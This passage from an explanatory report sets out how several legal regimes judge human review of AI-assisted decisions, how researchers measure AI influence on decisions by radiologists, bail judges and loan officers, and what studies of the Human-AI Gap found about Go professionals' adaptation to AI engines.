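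The UK test depends on what the bank's reviewer did with each file. A minute is enough if she only has to check a payslip to confirm that the applicant earns less than the bank's fixed minimum. It is far too short to review three years of a self-employed applicant's accounts, so if she refused him after a minute, the ICO would probably class the refusal as automated. To argue otherwise, the bank would need to know which documents she opened and what training she had. It would also need evidence that she could reject a recommendation without being penalised, since the ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident of this.

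British law also lets the bank acknowledge that the AI decides and provide the safeguards for automated decisions, so that applicants are told about the automated decision and can have a person look at it again. If the bank instead relies on the officer's signature when she has not really reviewed the file, applicants get neither a human decision nor those safeguards.

Under California's test, the bank would need much the same facts about the officer's knowledge, analysis and authority. However, a federal financial privacy law covers most of the data in a consumer loan application, and California exempts such data from its privacy rules. The officer therefore illustrates how the test works, but it is unlikely to apply to her.

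In Colorado, the presumption of material influence would apply to every loan where she saw and followed the AI's recommendation. Under Standard 1, the bank's best evidence would be a note of her view written before she saw the recommendation. Under Standard 2, the bank would need to show that she analysed substantial other information, which is implausible for most one-minute reviews. The choice of standard would matter more for a conscientious colleague who reads the AI's recommendation first and then spends an hour on the file. She would probably satisfy Standard 2, but under Standard 1 she would have no earlier note and would have to look for other evidence of independence.

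Under Article 14, an inspector would examine whether the software lets the person overseeing it understand and reject its output, and whether the bank chose someone competent and gave her enough authority. The inspector would not need facts about individual loans. The person overseeing the software could agree with it every time without putting the bank in breach.

If a court applied the test from *Loomis*, the bank would need her reasons, other than the score, for each refusal. Under a rule like the Supreme People's Court's, it would mainly need to show that the decision was hers to make. If her job were to pass on investment advice, the EU rule would make the bank responsible even if she never opened a file.

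"Strongly", "meaningful" and "determinative" describe a degree of influence, but none of these rules includes a way to measure it. The available evidence, such as time spent and documents opened, mostly shows whether the officer had a chance to think for herself. She could spend half an hour on a file, meet every one of the ICO's criteria, and still refuse a loan she would have approved if she hadn't seen the AI's recommendation first.

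## Measuring AI's influence on a single decision

A bank can find out what its loan officer would have done without the AI by having her decide before she sees its recommendation. She then reads the recommendation and decides again. If nothing else changed in between, the difference between her two decisions is the AI's influence on that loan. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge and the AI as the advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI when they should, and 20 of them used two or more steps like these.

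### One hundred scans

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 scans for tumours. For each scan, she records a yes or no answer, sees the AI's answer, and then records a final one. When her first answer differs from the AI's, exactly one of them is right.

| | Scans | Her first answer right | AI right | She switches to the AI's answer | Her final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first answer, both right | 54 | 54 | 54 | – | 54 |
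| Same first answer, both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Different answers, AI right | 30 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Different answers, radiologist right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 84 | 30 | 82 |

The agreement rate, or share of final decisions that match the AI's, is

(60 + 24 + 6) / 100 = 90%.

The switch fraction covers only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. It is the share of those in which she adopted the AI's answer:

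(24 + 6) / 40 = 75%.

For decisions about amounts, such as the size of a loan, researchers use the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

The lender who went from $10,000 to $14,000 when the software recommended $20,000 gave its advice a weight of 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. Some versions of the formula ignore minus signs, which is a mistake if people sometimes move away from the advice. These versions would also give 0.4 to a lender who cut her offer from $10,000 to $6,000, when her score should be −0.4. If "tumour" counts as 1 and "no tumour" as 0, the radiologist's weight of advice is 1 when she switches and 0 when she doesn't. Her average over the 40 disagreements is therefore 0.75, the same as her switch fraction. The formula is undefined for the other 60 scans, where she and the AI initially agreed, because it would divide by zero.

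None of these three measures takes account of whether the AI was right. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out two ratios that do. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she kept against wrong advice:

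relative AI reliance = 24 / 30 = 0.80

relative self-reliance = 4 / 10 = 0.40.

The AI changed 30 of the radiologist's decisions, although a hospital that knew only the 90% agreement rate might conclude that the AI had made nearly all of them. Those changes corrected 24 of her mistakes and introduced 6 new ones, raising her score from 64 to 82. She would have scored 84 by accepting every AI answer. She overrode the AI on 10 scans and was right on 4 of them, but she needed to be right on 5 to match that score.

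The first answers also prevent the AI's harm from being overstated. The AI was wrong on 16 scans, and the radiologist's final answer matched it on 12. On 6 of those 12, she had made the same mistake before she saw the AI's answer. Many experiments would still put her over-reliance at 75%, because they count every final decision that matches wrong advice.

Casolin and colleagues also describe two odds ratios that Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed. The ratio for automation bias divides the odds that wrong advice misleads the person by the odds that she correctly resists it. Here it is (6/94) / (4/96), or about 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that she gave up right answers after wrong advice more often than she kept them. The ratio for algorithm aversion divides the odds that she rejects right advice by the odds that she accepts it. Here it is (6/94) / (24/76), or about 0.2, so she accepted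 right advice much more often than she rejected it.

### What the two ratios leave out

Both reliance ratios are worth reporting because a change to the software can improve one and leave the other unchanged or make it worse. In an experiment that Casolin and colleagues cite, people corrected more of their mistakes when the AI highlighted the features behind its advice, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. In the team's own experiment, with 274 participants, explanations that included similar examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but also made people rely more on its wrong recommendations. A hospital that bought software for its clear explanations could therefore end up with more errors caused by following wrong advice.

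The ratios do not show whether the radiologist should keep her veto. If she had adopted the AI's answer every time, her ratios would have been 1 and 0, and she would have been right on two more scans despite a self-reliance of 0.

Relative self-reliance is also the harder of the two to measure, because a good AI is seldom wrong in cases where the person's first answer was right. The radiologist's 0.40 comes from only 10 scans, so the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. If the AI were right 98% of the time, it would make about 20 errors in 1,000 scans, and her first answer would be right on only some of those. With a more accurate AI, a hospital therefore needs more cases to find out whether its doctors can catch the AI's mistakes.

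### Comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker

Both ratios depend on how decisions turned out, which can be unfair. If the AI is right in 27 out of 28 disagreements of a certain kind, the radiologist should follow it in all 28, yet the one case where the AI was wrong would lower her measured self-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the person with an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, but doesn't know the answer to this one.

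Suppose that 12 of the 40 disagreements involve patients whose notes mention an earlier operation, which the AI does not take into account. The radiologist's first answer is right in 9 of these. In the other 28, the AI is right in 27. Four scores then matter:

| | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the AI, the better of the two | 84 |
| Benchmark: follow the radiologist on the 12 and the AI on the 28 | 90 |
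| The ideal decision-maker, if made to follow the AI in 75% of disagreements | 89 |
| The radiologist's actual final decisions | 82 |

For the third score, the ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI as often as the radiologist did, which was in 30 of the 40 disagreements. It would otherwise follow the AI in only 28, or 70%, so it must also follow it in 2 of the 12 cases where she is usually right. Doing so lowers its chance of being right from 75% to 25% in each case, which means one fewer right answer on average across the two.

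The radiologist's final score is 8 points below the benchmark. The radiologist loses 1 point by following the AI slightly too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 7 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the 6 points that a perfect combination could add to the baseline, which gives about 0.17 and 1.17. A total above 1 means the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

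The two losses need different remedies. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI less could gain about one scan, while teaching her when an old operation matters could gain up to seven. A hospital that looked only at her switch fraction would think she had little left to learn, because her 75% is close to the ideal 70%.

The same approach shows when a mistake in reliance hardly matters. If the AI and the radiologist were both guessing, any switch fraction from 0% to 100% would lead to about the same number of errors, so calling any of these fractions over-reliance would be pointless.

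The drawback is that someone has to work out how often the person and the AI are each right in every kind of case, which takes many cases with known answers. It also takes a good idea of which facts matter. A hospital that didn't think to group patients by earlier operations would set the benchmark at 84 and miss the problem.

### The trouble with asking first

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's changes the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people who saw an AI's suggestion straight away rarely thought analytically about it. Designers sometimes counter this by making people commit to their own prediction first, which has reduced reliance on AI. If a hospital shows radiologists the AI's finding as soon as they open a scan, the AI may therefore influence them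 more than an experiment that asks for a first answer would suggest.

The hospital can't solve this by asking for her "first" answer after she has seen the AI's. By then the advice may have anchored her, so that she judges the scan by how far it departs from the AI's finding. If the AI had already persuaded her on all 30 scans, her first and final answers would be identical. Her switch fraction would be zero, and the hospital would record no influence even though the AI had decided the results.

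People can also change their answers because they looked again. On a yes-or-no question, a radiologist who notices her own mistake on a second look will switch to the AI's answer even if the AI didn't influence her. Researchers can correct for this by giving some participants a second look without advice. If those participants reversed 5% of their answers, about 2 of the radiologist's 30 switches might have happened without the AI's advice.

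Most of the experiments also bear little resemblance to professional work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers, on tasks that included classifying birds and finding a way through a maze. Seven used a simulated AI, and most measured one-off encounters. They also found little research on advice from generative AI, which often concerns questions with no single right answer. The formulas apply equally well to a cardiologist's decisions, but results from tasks like solving mazes are weak evidence of what her switch fraction would be.

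Few workplaces record a professional's answer before they see the AI's. Doing so takes time, and professionals may also worry about legal liability. If a radiologist writes "tumour", then accepts the AI's "no tumour", and the patient does have a tumour, the radiologist's first answer is strong evidence for the patient's lawyer.

### Hiding the advice at random

A court can measure an AI's influence without asking any judge to decide twice. It withholds the AI's recommendation from judges in randomly chosen cases and compares their decisions with those in the remaining cases. Because the cases are chosen at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so any difference in decisions beyond chance is the AI's average influence.

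Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many American courts use, draws on age and criminal history to rate the chance that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. The percentages below come from their counts for 1,891 first arrests.

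| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the recommendation was release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the score in about three-quarters of cases when they saw it and in nearly 70% when it was hidden. Showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. A court that always showed the score could not have measured this effect, because it would have had only the first figure. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, because judges required it more often when the score recommended it and less often when it didn't. The total alone would therefore have suggested that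 the score had no influence.

The 5.6 points are a net figure. If the score moved judges towards its recommendation in 8 cases out of 100 and away from it in about 2, the result would be about the same. The estimate suggests that the score changed at least 5.6% of decisions, but nobody can tell which ones. A defendant who wants to know whether it changed his own bail decision would need to know what the judge had decided before seeing the score.

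#### Whether the influence improved the decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined whether judges made fewer mistakes when they saw the score. They counted two things as mistakes: releasing someone who then gets into trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind can't be observed directly because of the selective labels problem.

Random assignment provides a way around this. Imagine 1,000 defendants in each group. About the same number in each, say 750, would behave well if released, although the court doesn't know that number. If judges release 600 of these people without the score and 620 with it, then unnecessary bail must have fallen by 20. The total cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether it was 750 or 800. The change in mistakes is therefore

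(change in people released who get into trouble) − (change in people released who behave well),

and a court can observe both parts. If it considers unnecessary bail only half as bad as a bad release, it multiplies the second part by one half. The method requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw the score, because that knowledge might itself affect how they behave.

The score did not significantly reduce the judges' mistakes. This fits with the finding that following the score every time would probably have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. Llama 3, a language model given the same information as the score, was also too harsh. The trial therefore demonstrates well how to measure influence, but it does not test what happens when judges get advice from an AI that outperforms them. The data were also interim,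 covering around 40% of the cases in the trial.

#### The same score in Utah

A second trial shows that agreement rates can mislead when used to compare two courts. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the score's recommendations. They required cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of those decided with it.

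The published figures imply that showing Utah judges the score raised their overall agreement with it from about 42% to 48%. They agreed with the score far less often than Wisconsin judges did, but seeing it changed agreement by almost the same amount in both states, about 6 points. An agreement rate mostly reflects how often judges would have agreed with the score without seeing it.

In Utah, the score made judges more lenient on average. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful one considers unnecessary bail, and Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing the score became stronger as they assumed greater harm. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released. A judge who follows the score treats three high-risk defendants alike, even though cash bail might prevent one from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and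 make the third more likely to commit one.

AI's modest influence in these two trials seems typical of courts so far. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

#### When hiding the advice would do harm

Withholding a risk score is harmless if the score doesn't improve decisions, but patients could die if a hospital withholds the findings of a cancer detector that outperforms radiologists. The hospital can avoid this by delaying the AI's finding instead of withholding it. For a random 5% of scans, the radiologist would record her own reading before seeing the AI's finding. For the rest, she would see the finding immediately, as usual.

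The hospital could then compare the first readings in the 5% with the final reports on the other 95% of scans. In the earlier example, the radiologist's first answers matched the AI's on 60% of scans and her final answers on 90%. If her ordinary reports matched the AI's findings 95% of the time, the AI's average influence in normal work would be at least 35 percentage points, compared with 30 when she had to answer first. Every patient would still get the benefit of the AI before the report was final. But she might read the scans in the 5% less carefully if she knew the AI's finding was about to appear.

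The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the effect precisely. The Wisconsin trial needed nearly 1,900 cases to get a standard error of 2 points, and halving that error would take about four times as many. A large radiology department could collect that many scans fairly quickly, but a small court might need years.

### What to record

An organisation that stores only the AI's recommendation and the final decision can calculate only how often the two agree. To measure influence, it also needs to record whether and when the person saw the recommendation, and whether this was randomised. It has to store the recommendations it hides, so that it can tell how often people agree with the AI without seeing its advice. It should also record which version of the AI gave the advice, because the effect of an update during the measurement period could be mistaken for a change in how people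 make decisions.

The remaining records differ by field:

| | Hospital | Criminal court | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Reading of the scan before the AI's finding appears | Bail decision before the score appears | Loan amount and interest rate before the recommendation appears |
| Facts the person had | Scan, notes and earlier scans | Charges, police statement and criminal history | Application, accounts and notes of calls |
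| Outcome | Biopsy or later diagnosis | Missed court dates and new arrests | Repayment |
| When the outcome is missing | Nobody follows up a patient with a clear scan | The judge keeps the defendant in jail | The bank refuses the loan |

The facts that the decision-maker had are easy to neglect, but without them nobody can distinguish a good override of the AI from a hunch. Utah's courts gave researchers the police statements and other material that judges saw, so the researchers could compare defendants who looked alike to the judge. A hospital would find it harder to collect everything a doctor knew, because she may act on something a patient told her in the corridor. It could ask her to write down any fact that changed her mind, at least in a sample of cases.

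A bank should save the amount its loan officer first chose, as well as whether she approved the loan. A log of approvals would show no influence on the lender who raised her offer to $14,000, because she approved the loan both times.

Organisations should start keeping these records before they introduce the AI. Once a judge has seen hundreds of the software's scores, she may have learned to assess cases the way it does, so even the decisions she makes with the score hidden may differ from those she would have made if she had never used it.

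## The Human-AI Gap: how experts adapt to AI over time

Adaptation is a lasting change in how experts decide after AI becomes available. To measure it, researchers need to follow decisions for years and compare them with a fixed standard. Hiding the AI's advice at random cannot detect adaptation, because experts who have already adapted decide both the cases with advice and the cases without it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) proposed a measure of adaptation, the Human-AI Gap, in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* and tried it out on the board game Go.

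In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Archives hold every move of the major professional games, and each game has a clear winner under the rules. Software now plays far better than any person, a change that came suddenly. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, although Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. Professionals may not use software during a match, so they can rely only on what they remember from studying with it.

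### How the gap works

A Go program has a value function, which estimates how good a position is for a player, roughly as a chance of winning. To score a human move, researchers return to the position the player faced and ask the program which move it would make. The program then values the position after its own move and the position after the player's:

Human-AI Gap = V(state after the AI's move) − V(state after the person's move).

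Both values come from the AI. Suppose it estimates that the player has a 62% chance of winning with the AI's move and a 58.5% chance with her own. The gap is 3.5 percentage points. It would be zero if she had chosen the AI's move.

A match rate, the Go version of the agreement rate, would show only that she chose a different move. Suppose she had two other options, worth 61.8% and 40%. Both would count as mismatches, but the first has a gap of 0.2 points and the second a gap of 22. A player who replaced terrible moves with nearly perfect ones could improve a lot without changing her match rate.

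The gap also lets us compare decisions made in different positions. Suppose a player makes a move that leaves her with a 28% chance of winning, when the best available move would have left her with 29%. In another position, her move leaves her with a 60% chance, when the best would have left her with 75%. By this measure, her first decision was better, because it fell 1 percentage point short of the best move and the second fell 15 points short.

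The only human data the measure needs is a record of people's decisions and the situations they faced. Unlike the reliance ratios, it does not require players to give a first answer before they see the AI's, and researchers can use it to score games played decades before the AI existed. However, the gap does not show why a decision was good or bad. If the gap falls after an AI appears, researchers still need a comparison group or other evidence to attribute the fall to the AI.

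Chess researchers were already scoring human moves with software. Shin and colleagues cite work by Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) on human and computer preferences, and a study by Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) that used the share of optimal moves. Chess players also use centipawn loss, the same subtraction in hundredths of a pawn. Shin and colleagues' contribution was to use the subtraction to track how experts respond to a superior AI.

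#### When the AI's valuation can mislead

The AI has to be clearly better than the people it scores. If the two were equally good, the AI would be wrong about as often as the player when they disagreed, so a large gap wouldn't show that the player had chosen worse moves. Even a superior AI can misjudge some positions, because certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead Go programs (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*). If a player found a better move than the AI's in such a position, the AI would probably score it as a mistake.

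If the gap measures how well people play, it should be smaller for winners than for losers. Shin and colleagues compared about 990,000 moves by the winners and losers of professional matches, and found an average gap of 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is small compared with the variation between moves, but it is in the expected direction. This comparison is also a fairly independent check, because the program learned by playing against itself and not from human results.

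The value function must also measure what the player is trying to achieve. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory. By that standard, programs in computer tournaments made errors on 21% of their moves and modern professionals on 5%. Much of this gap was misleading, because a program far ahead gives up territory to make its win safer, and one far behind keeps playing desperate moves where a person would resign. In games that were still undecided, the programs' error rate was 2.1% and the professionals' was 4.4%.

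Using the chance of winning avoids that problem but makes mistakes hard to see in lopsided games. A player who is already 99% certain to win can make a clumsy move and barely lower that chance, so the mistake adds little to the gap.

### What happened to Korean professionals

Shin and colleagues scored about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero, an open-source program (or "engine") based on AlphaGo's methods. The average gap was 3.49 points, but the median was 1.68, because most gaps were small and a minority of bad moves raised the average.

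The gap was small in the opening, grew as the players began to fight over territory, and shrank again towards the end. Shin and colleagues suggest that late moves are easier because fewer options remain. A more important reason may be that many games are nearly decided by then, so a mistake can hardly change the chance of winning. Cerioli and colleagues' data fit this explanation better, since the professionals' error rate in undecided games kept rising and approached 15% near the end.

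AlphaGo's victory barely changed the gap. For the next year and a half, players could study AlphaGo's moves but could not run the program. Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017, and other engines and study tools soon followed. These tools showed several candidate moves for any position, the chance of winning after each, and how play would probably continue. The gap then narrowed markedly, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game, but hardly changed between moves 51 and 140. Shin and colleagues concluded that experts learn from an AI when they can see its reasoning, and that seeing only its actions may not be enough.

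#### The players in military service

Something other than AI might have improved Korean Go after 2017, so Shin and colleagues looked for professionals who could not use AI engines. South Korean men must spend 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Most live on a base, get a short leave every other month, and have neither the time nor the powerful computer needed to study with an engine. The comparison group was players whose service had kept them from using the engines for at least six months.

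The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among players in service from the change among players with access. If the gap fell by 0.40 points among players with access and by 0.12 among those in service, the estimated effect of access would be −0.28 points. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The table gives the actual estimates, in percentage points per move over the first 50 moves.

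| Comparison | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo, before the open-source engines | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| After the open-source engines | −0.278 | 0.094 |
| Both periods together | −0.157 | 0.099 |
| Placebo test, before AlphaGo | 0.081 | 0.090 |

The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.46 to −0.09, so the improvement among players with access is unlikely to be due to chance. The first estimate is much less certain. Its interval, about −0.34 to 0.19, includes both zero and −0.278, so the data are consistent with AlphaGo's moves having taught players nothing or as much as the engines later did.

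Shin and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether military life itself worsens a player's judgment. They compared players who served in 2015 with those who did not, using only games from before AlphaGo. The estimated effect was close to zero, giving no evidence that service mattered, but it was not precise enough to rule out a small effect.

The placebo test cannot separate the effect of learning from software from that of learning from other people who used it. After 2017, a player on a military base went without the engines, but also without conversations and practice games with colleagues who had studied them. The figure of −0.278 therefore combines both effects. Both kinds of learning count as adaptation to AI, but only learning from the software could depend directly on seeing its reasoning.

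### Whether seeing the AI's reasoning made the difference

#### Slow diffusion

Professionals may simply have needed a long time to absorb AlphaGo's moves, which were so unconventional that they had heated debates about what the moves meant. In May 2017, only five months before Leela Zero came out, DeepMind also published 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. Some of the later improvement might have come from studying those games. The military comparison does not rule this out, because players in service also had less time to study AlphaGo's games.

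Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, date the arrival of useful software earlier, to February 2017, when an update gave Leela, an older program, methods like AlphaGo's and made it stronger than any human player. They scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves in all. Before the update, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move compared with the AI's choice. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less, a 30.5% improvement.

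If February is the right date, players already had a strong engine for eight months of Shin and colleagues' AlphaGo-only period. The small effect in that period would then be partly evidence that people learn slowly from engines too. Choi and colleagues also found a gradual improvement. Move quality rose by 0.007 points per quarter before the update and by about 0.12 points per quarter afterwards. One would expect a steady climb like this if professionals took months to turn what they saw into better play, whatever the software showed them.

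#### Easier practice

An engine is also an opponent available at any hour, so players might have improved because they practised more rather than because they saw its valuations.

Choi and colleagues tested this with Crazy Stone, a weaker program released in 2015, and found no improvement after its release. But Crazy Stone's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results, was just under 2,000, while the best humans were rated about 3,800. The test shows that professionals gained nothing measurable from a program they could easily beat, but not whether they would have gained from practising against a superior program that showed them only its moves.

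Chess offers better evidence on that point. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from the decades when chess computers were spreading. Western Europeans could buy the machines from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union had almost no access until 1989. The Western players pulled ahead during those years, and their advantage disappeared once both groups had computers. Access added about 11 Elo points on average, which made a player rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent who had no computer.

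Several details suggest that practice against computers caused the improvement. Players who had fewer chess events nearby, and so fewer human opponents, gained more. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale seemed to benefit, which may explain why Crazy Stone did not help Go professionals. Early machines were better practice partners when they played Black, and their owners seemed to improve more as White, although this could be chance. Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived, not who owned a machine, so the true benefit to owners was probably larger than 11 points.

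According to Choi and colleagues, those chess computers gave only a single move. If so, people can learn from a stronger machine without seeing how it values the alternatives. The valuations may still have helped Go professionals, but this makes Shin and colleagues' explanation less convincing.

#### Feedback and reasons

The word "reasoning" also overstates what the engines show. A player can see that her move reduced her chance of winning from 60% to 40% and how play would probably continue, but not why her chance fell. She has to work that out herself by trying other moves and watching how the numbers change.

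Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, told an interviewer how this changed his training. Players used to replay a game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. Once an engine could show exactly where the winning chance had dropped, he considered that discussion almost meaningless. He is describing fast and accurate feedback on his own games, which AlphaGo's published games could not provide, even to a player who understood every move in them.

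An experiment could separate these explanations by showing one group of professionals only the engine's preferred move in positions from their own games, and showing another group its valuations and expected continuations as well. Both groups would get the same amount of practice. If the second group improved more, that would be good evidence for Shin and colleagues' reading. The existing studies support the simpler conclusion that professionals improved when they could consult a superior AI about any position they liked.

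### Who improved most

No one has records of how much each professional used the engines, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older players. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AlphaGo. Older and Japanese players also had access to the engines, so these comparisons probably understate the total effect of AI.

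The younger players also won more. Their success rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% in the next three years. Win rates are useful evidence because they do not depend on the AI's valuations. Players studied with Leela Zero, and both research teams used it to score them, so some of the smaller gap could have reflected a shared preference for certain moves, which would not raise win rates unless those moves were better. Some of the younger players would have improved as they matured anyway, though, and after adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues attribute only about 2.4 percentage points to the period after the engines arrived.

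Both strong and weak professionals improved. The gap shrank by up to 49.3% among the weakest and 44.8% among the top tenth, so the engines slightly narrowed the difference between weak and strong players. Players made a third fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lowered their win probability by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest mistake in a game shrank by 21.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding bad moves, which a match rate would have largely failed to measure.

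The benefit faded as games went on. The younger players' extra improvement was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty early in the game. An almost empty board offers so many possibilities that players used to rely on convention, and the AI could show them where the conventions were wrong. But opening positions also recur most often, so they are the easiest to memorise.

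After improving, professionals still lost about 1.7 points on an average opening move compared with the AI. A smaller gap shows that people have become better, but not that they add anything to the AI. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research, likewise distinguishes evidence that people improved from evidence that people and AI do better together.

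The human-AI gap may not measure everything that matters for beating human opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were worse at exploiting opponents' blunders. Chess computers do not make careless mistakes, so people who practised against them had less experience punishing such mistakes.

### Learning, memorising and copying

In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional played a 33-year-old star in a tournament with $175,000 in prize money. The match took place online because of the pandemic. She played extraordinarily well, which led to arguments on forums, and in November she admitted that she had used an AI program.

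Shin and colleagues scored the first 50 moves of all 52 matches in her career. Her gap averaged 1.02 points in the match where she cheated and 2.35 in the other 51, with standard deviations of 2.13 and 4.30. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so the software seems to have helped her mainly by preventing large mistakes.

Shin and colleagues already knew which match to examine, and that is much easier than finding cheaters among honest players. If cheating is rare, a test that catches every cheater could still flag many more honest players than cheaters, as can happen in screening for a rare disease. An unusually small Human-AI gap is therefore a reason to investigate a match, but not proof of cheating.

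In this case, her gap fell by more than half in a match where she may have learned nothing. Learning and copying the AI both shrink the gap, so a falling average does not show that experts have become more capable.

Players in Study 1, the analysis of the 1.3 million moves, were not supposed to use software during their matches. Unless cheating was common, their gap must have narrowed because of what they knew before they started playing. They could still have been copying the AI by memorising its openings. A player who does this will play well until the game leaves the memorised sequence.

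#### Tests of memorisation

A larger study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), examined this possibility by scoring 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a different engine, KataGo, and simulated 10,000 possible continuations for each decision. Its Decision Quality Index is 100% minus the Human-AI Gap, so a gap of 3.5 points gives an index of 96.5%. Decision quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

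If players had only memorised the AI's best moves, their other moves should not have improved. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice and found a similar rise in the quality of the rest.

They also looked at positions that nobody could have fully prepared for. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every sequence in the archive, yet players also improved between moves 21 and 50. Their replies improved even when an opponent had just departed from the AI's recommended line, which should have made it harder for anyone playing that line from memory.

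These results are strong evidence that players do more than recite whole openings, but weaker evidence against memorisation in general. An engine shows several good moves for each position, so a player could remember its second or third choice, and removing exact matches would not exclude that move. A familiar corner pattern can also appear in a new whole-board position, where a player could play the memorised corner moves correctly without understanding much about the rest of the board.

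We may not be able to draw a sharp line between memory and understanding. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite Chase and Simon's (1973) finding that chess experts depend heavily on recognising familiar patterns. A player who has absorbed thousands of patterns from an engine and uses them in the right places has learned something useful, even if she cannot explain it. Unlike the 13-year-old, she can still use them when the computer is off.

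### New moves and older trends

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more original. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the archive. That move tends to come later as the archive grows, because more sequences have already been played. After 2016, it began to come earlier.

The gap in quality between new and familiar moves also narrowed. Before the strong engines, a new move was on average about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11. Players may have learned from the engines which conventions they could safely abandon, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

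Professionals might have copied some of these new moves from AI. To test this, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the archive and dated them just before the engines arrived. The rise in novelty hardly changed. This is evidence against copying, but it is not conclusive, because professionals could have privately studied many sequences that were not in this sample.

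Play can become more novel and less varied at the same time. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge advanced while the diversity of play fell. This can happen if players abandon the old openings but mostly choose the same new ones. In that case, each player makes better decisions, but the profession explores fewer ideas and becomes more exposed to any mistake in the engines that all the players study.

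#### A change that began before AlphaGo

Go was already changing before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Strategic tension is the degree to which fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. When it is high, one move can affect several fights.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. AlphaGo may have accelerated the rise but cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with an earlier generation of Go programs, including the first versions of Crazy Stone. Those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after the 2015 release. A change in how people taught or played the game seems at least as plausible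 a cause.

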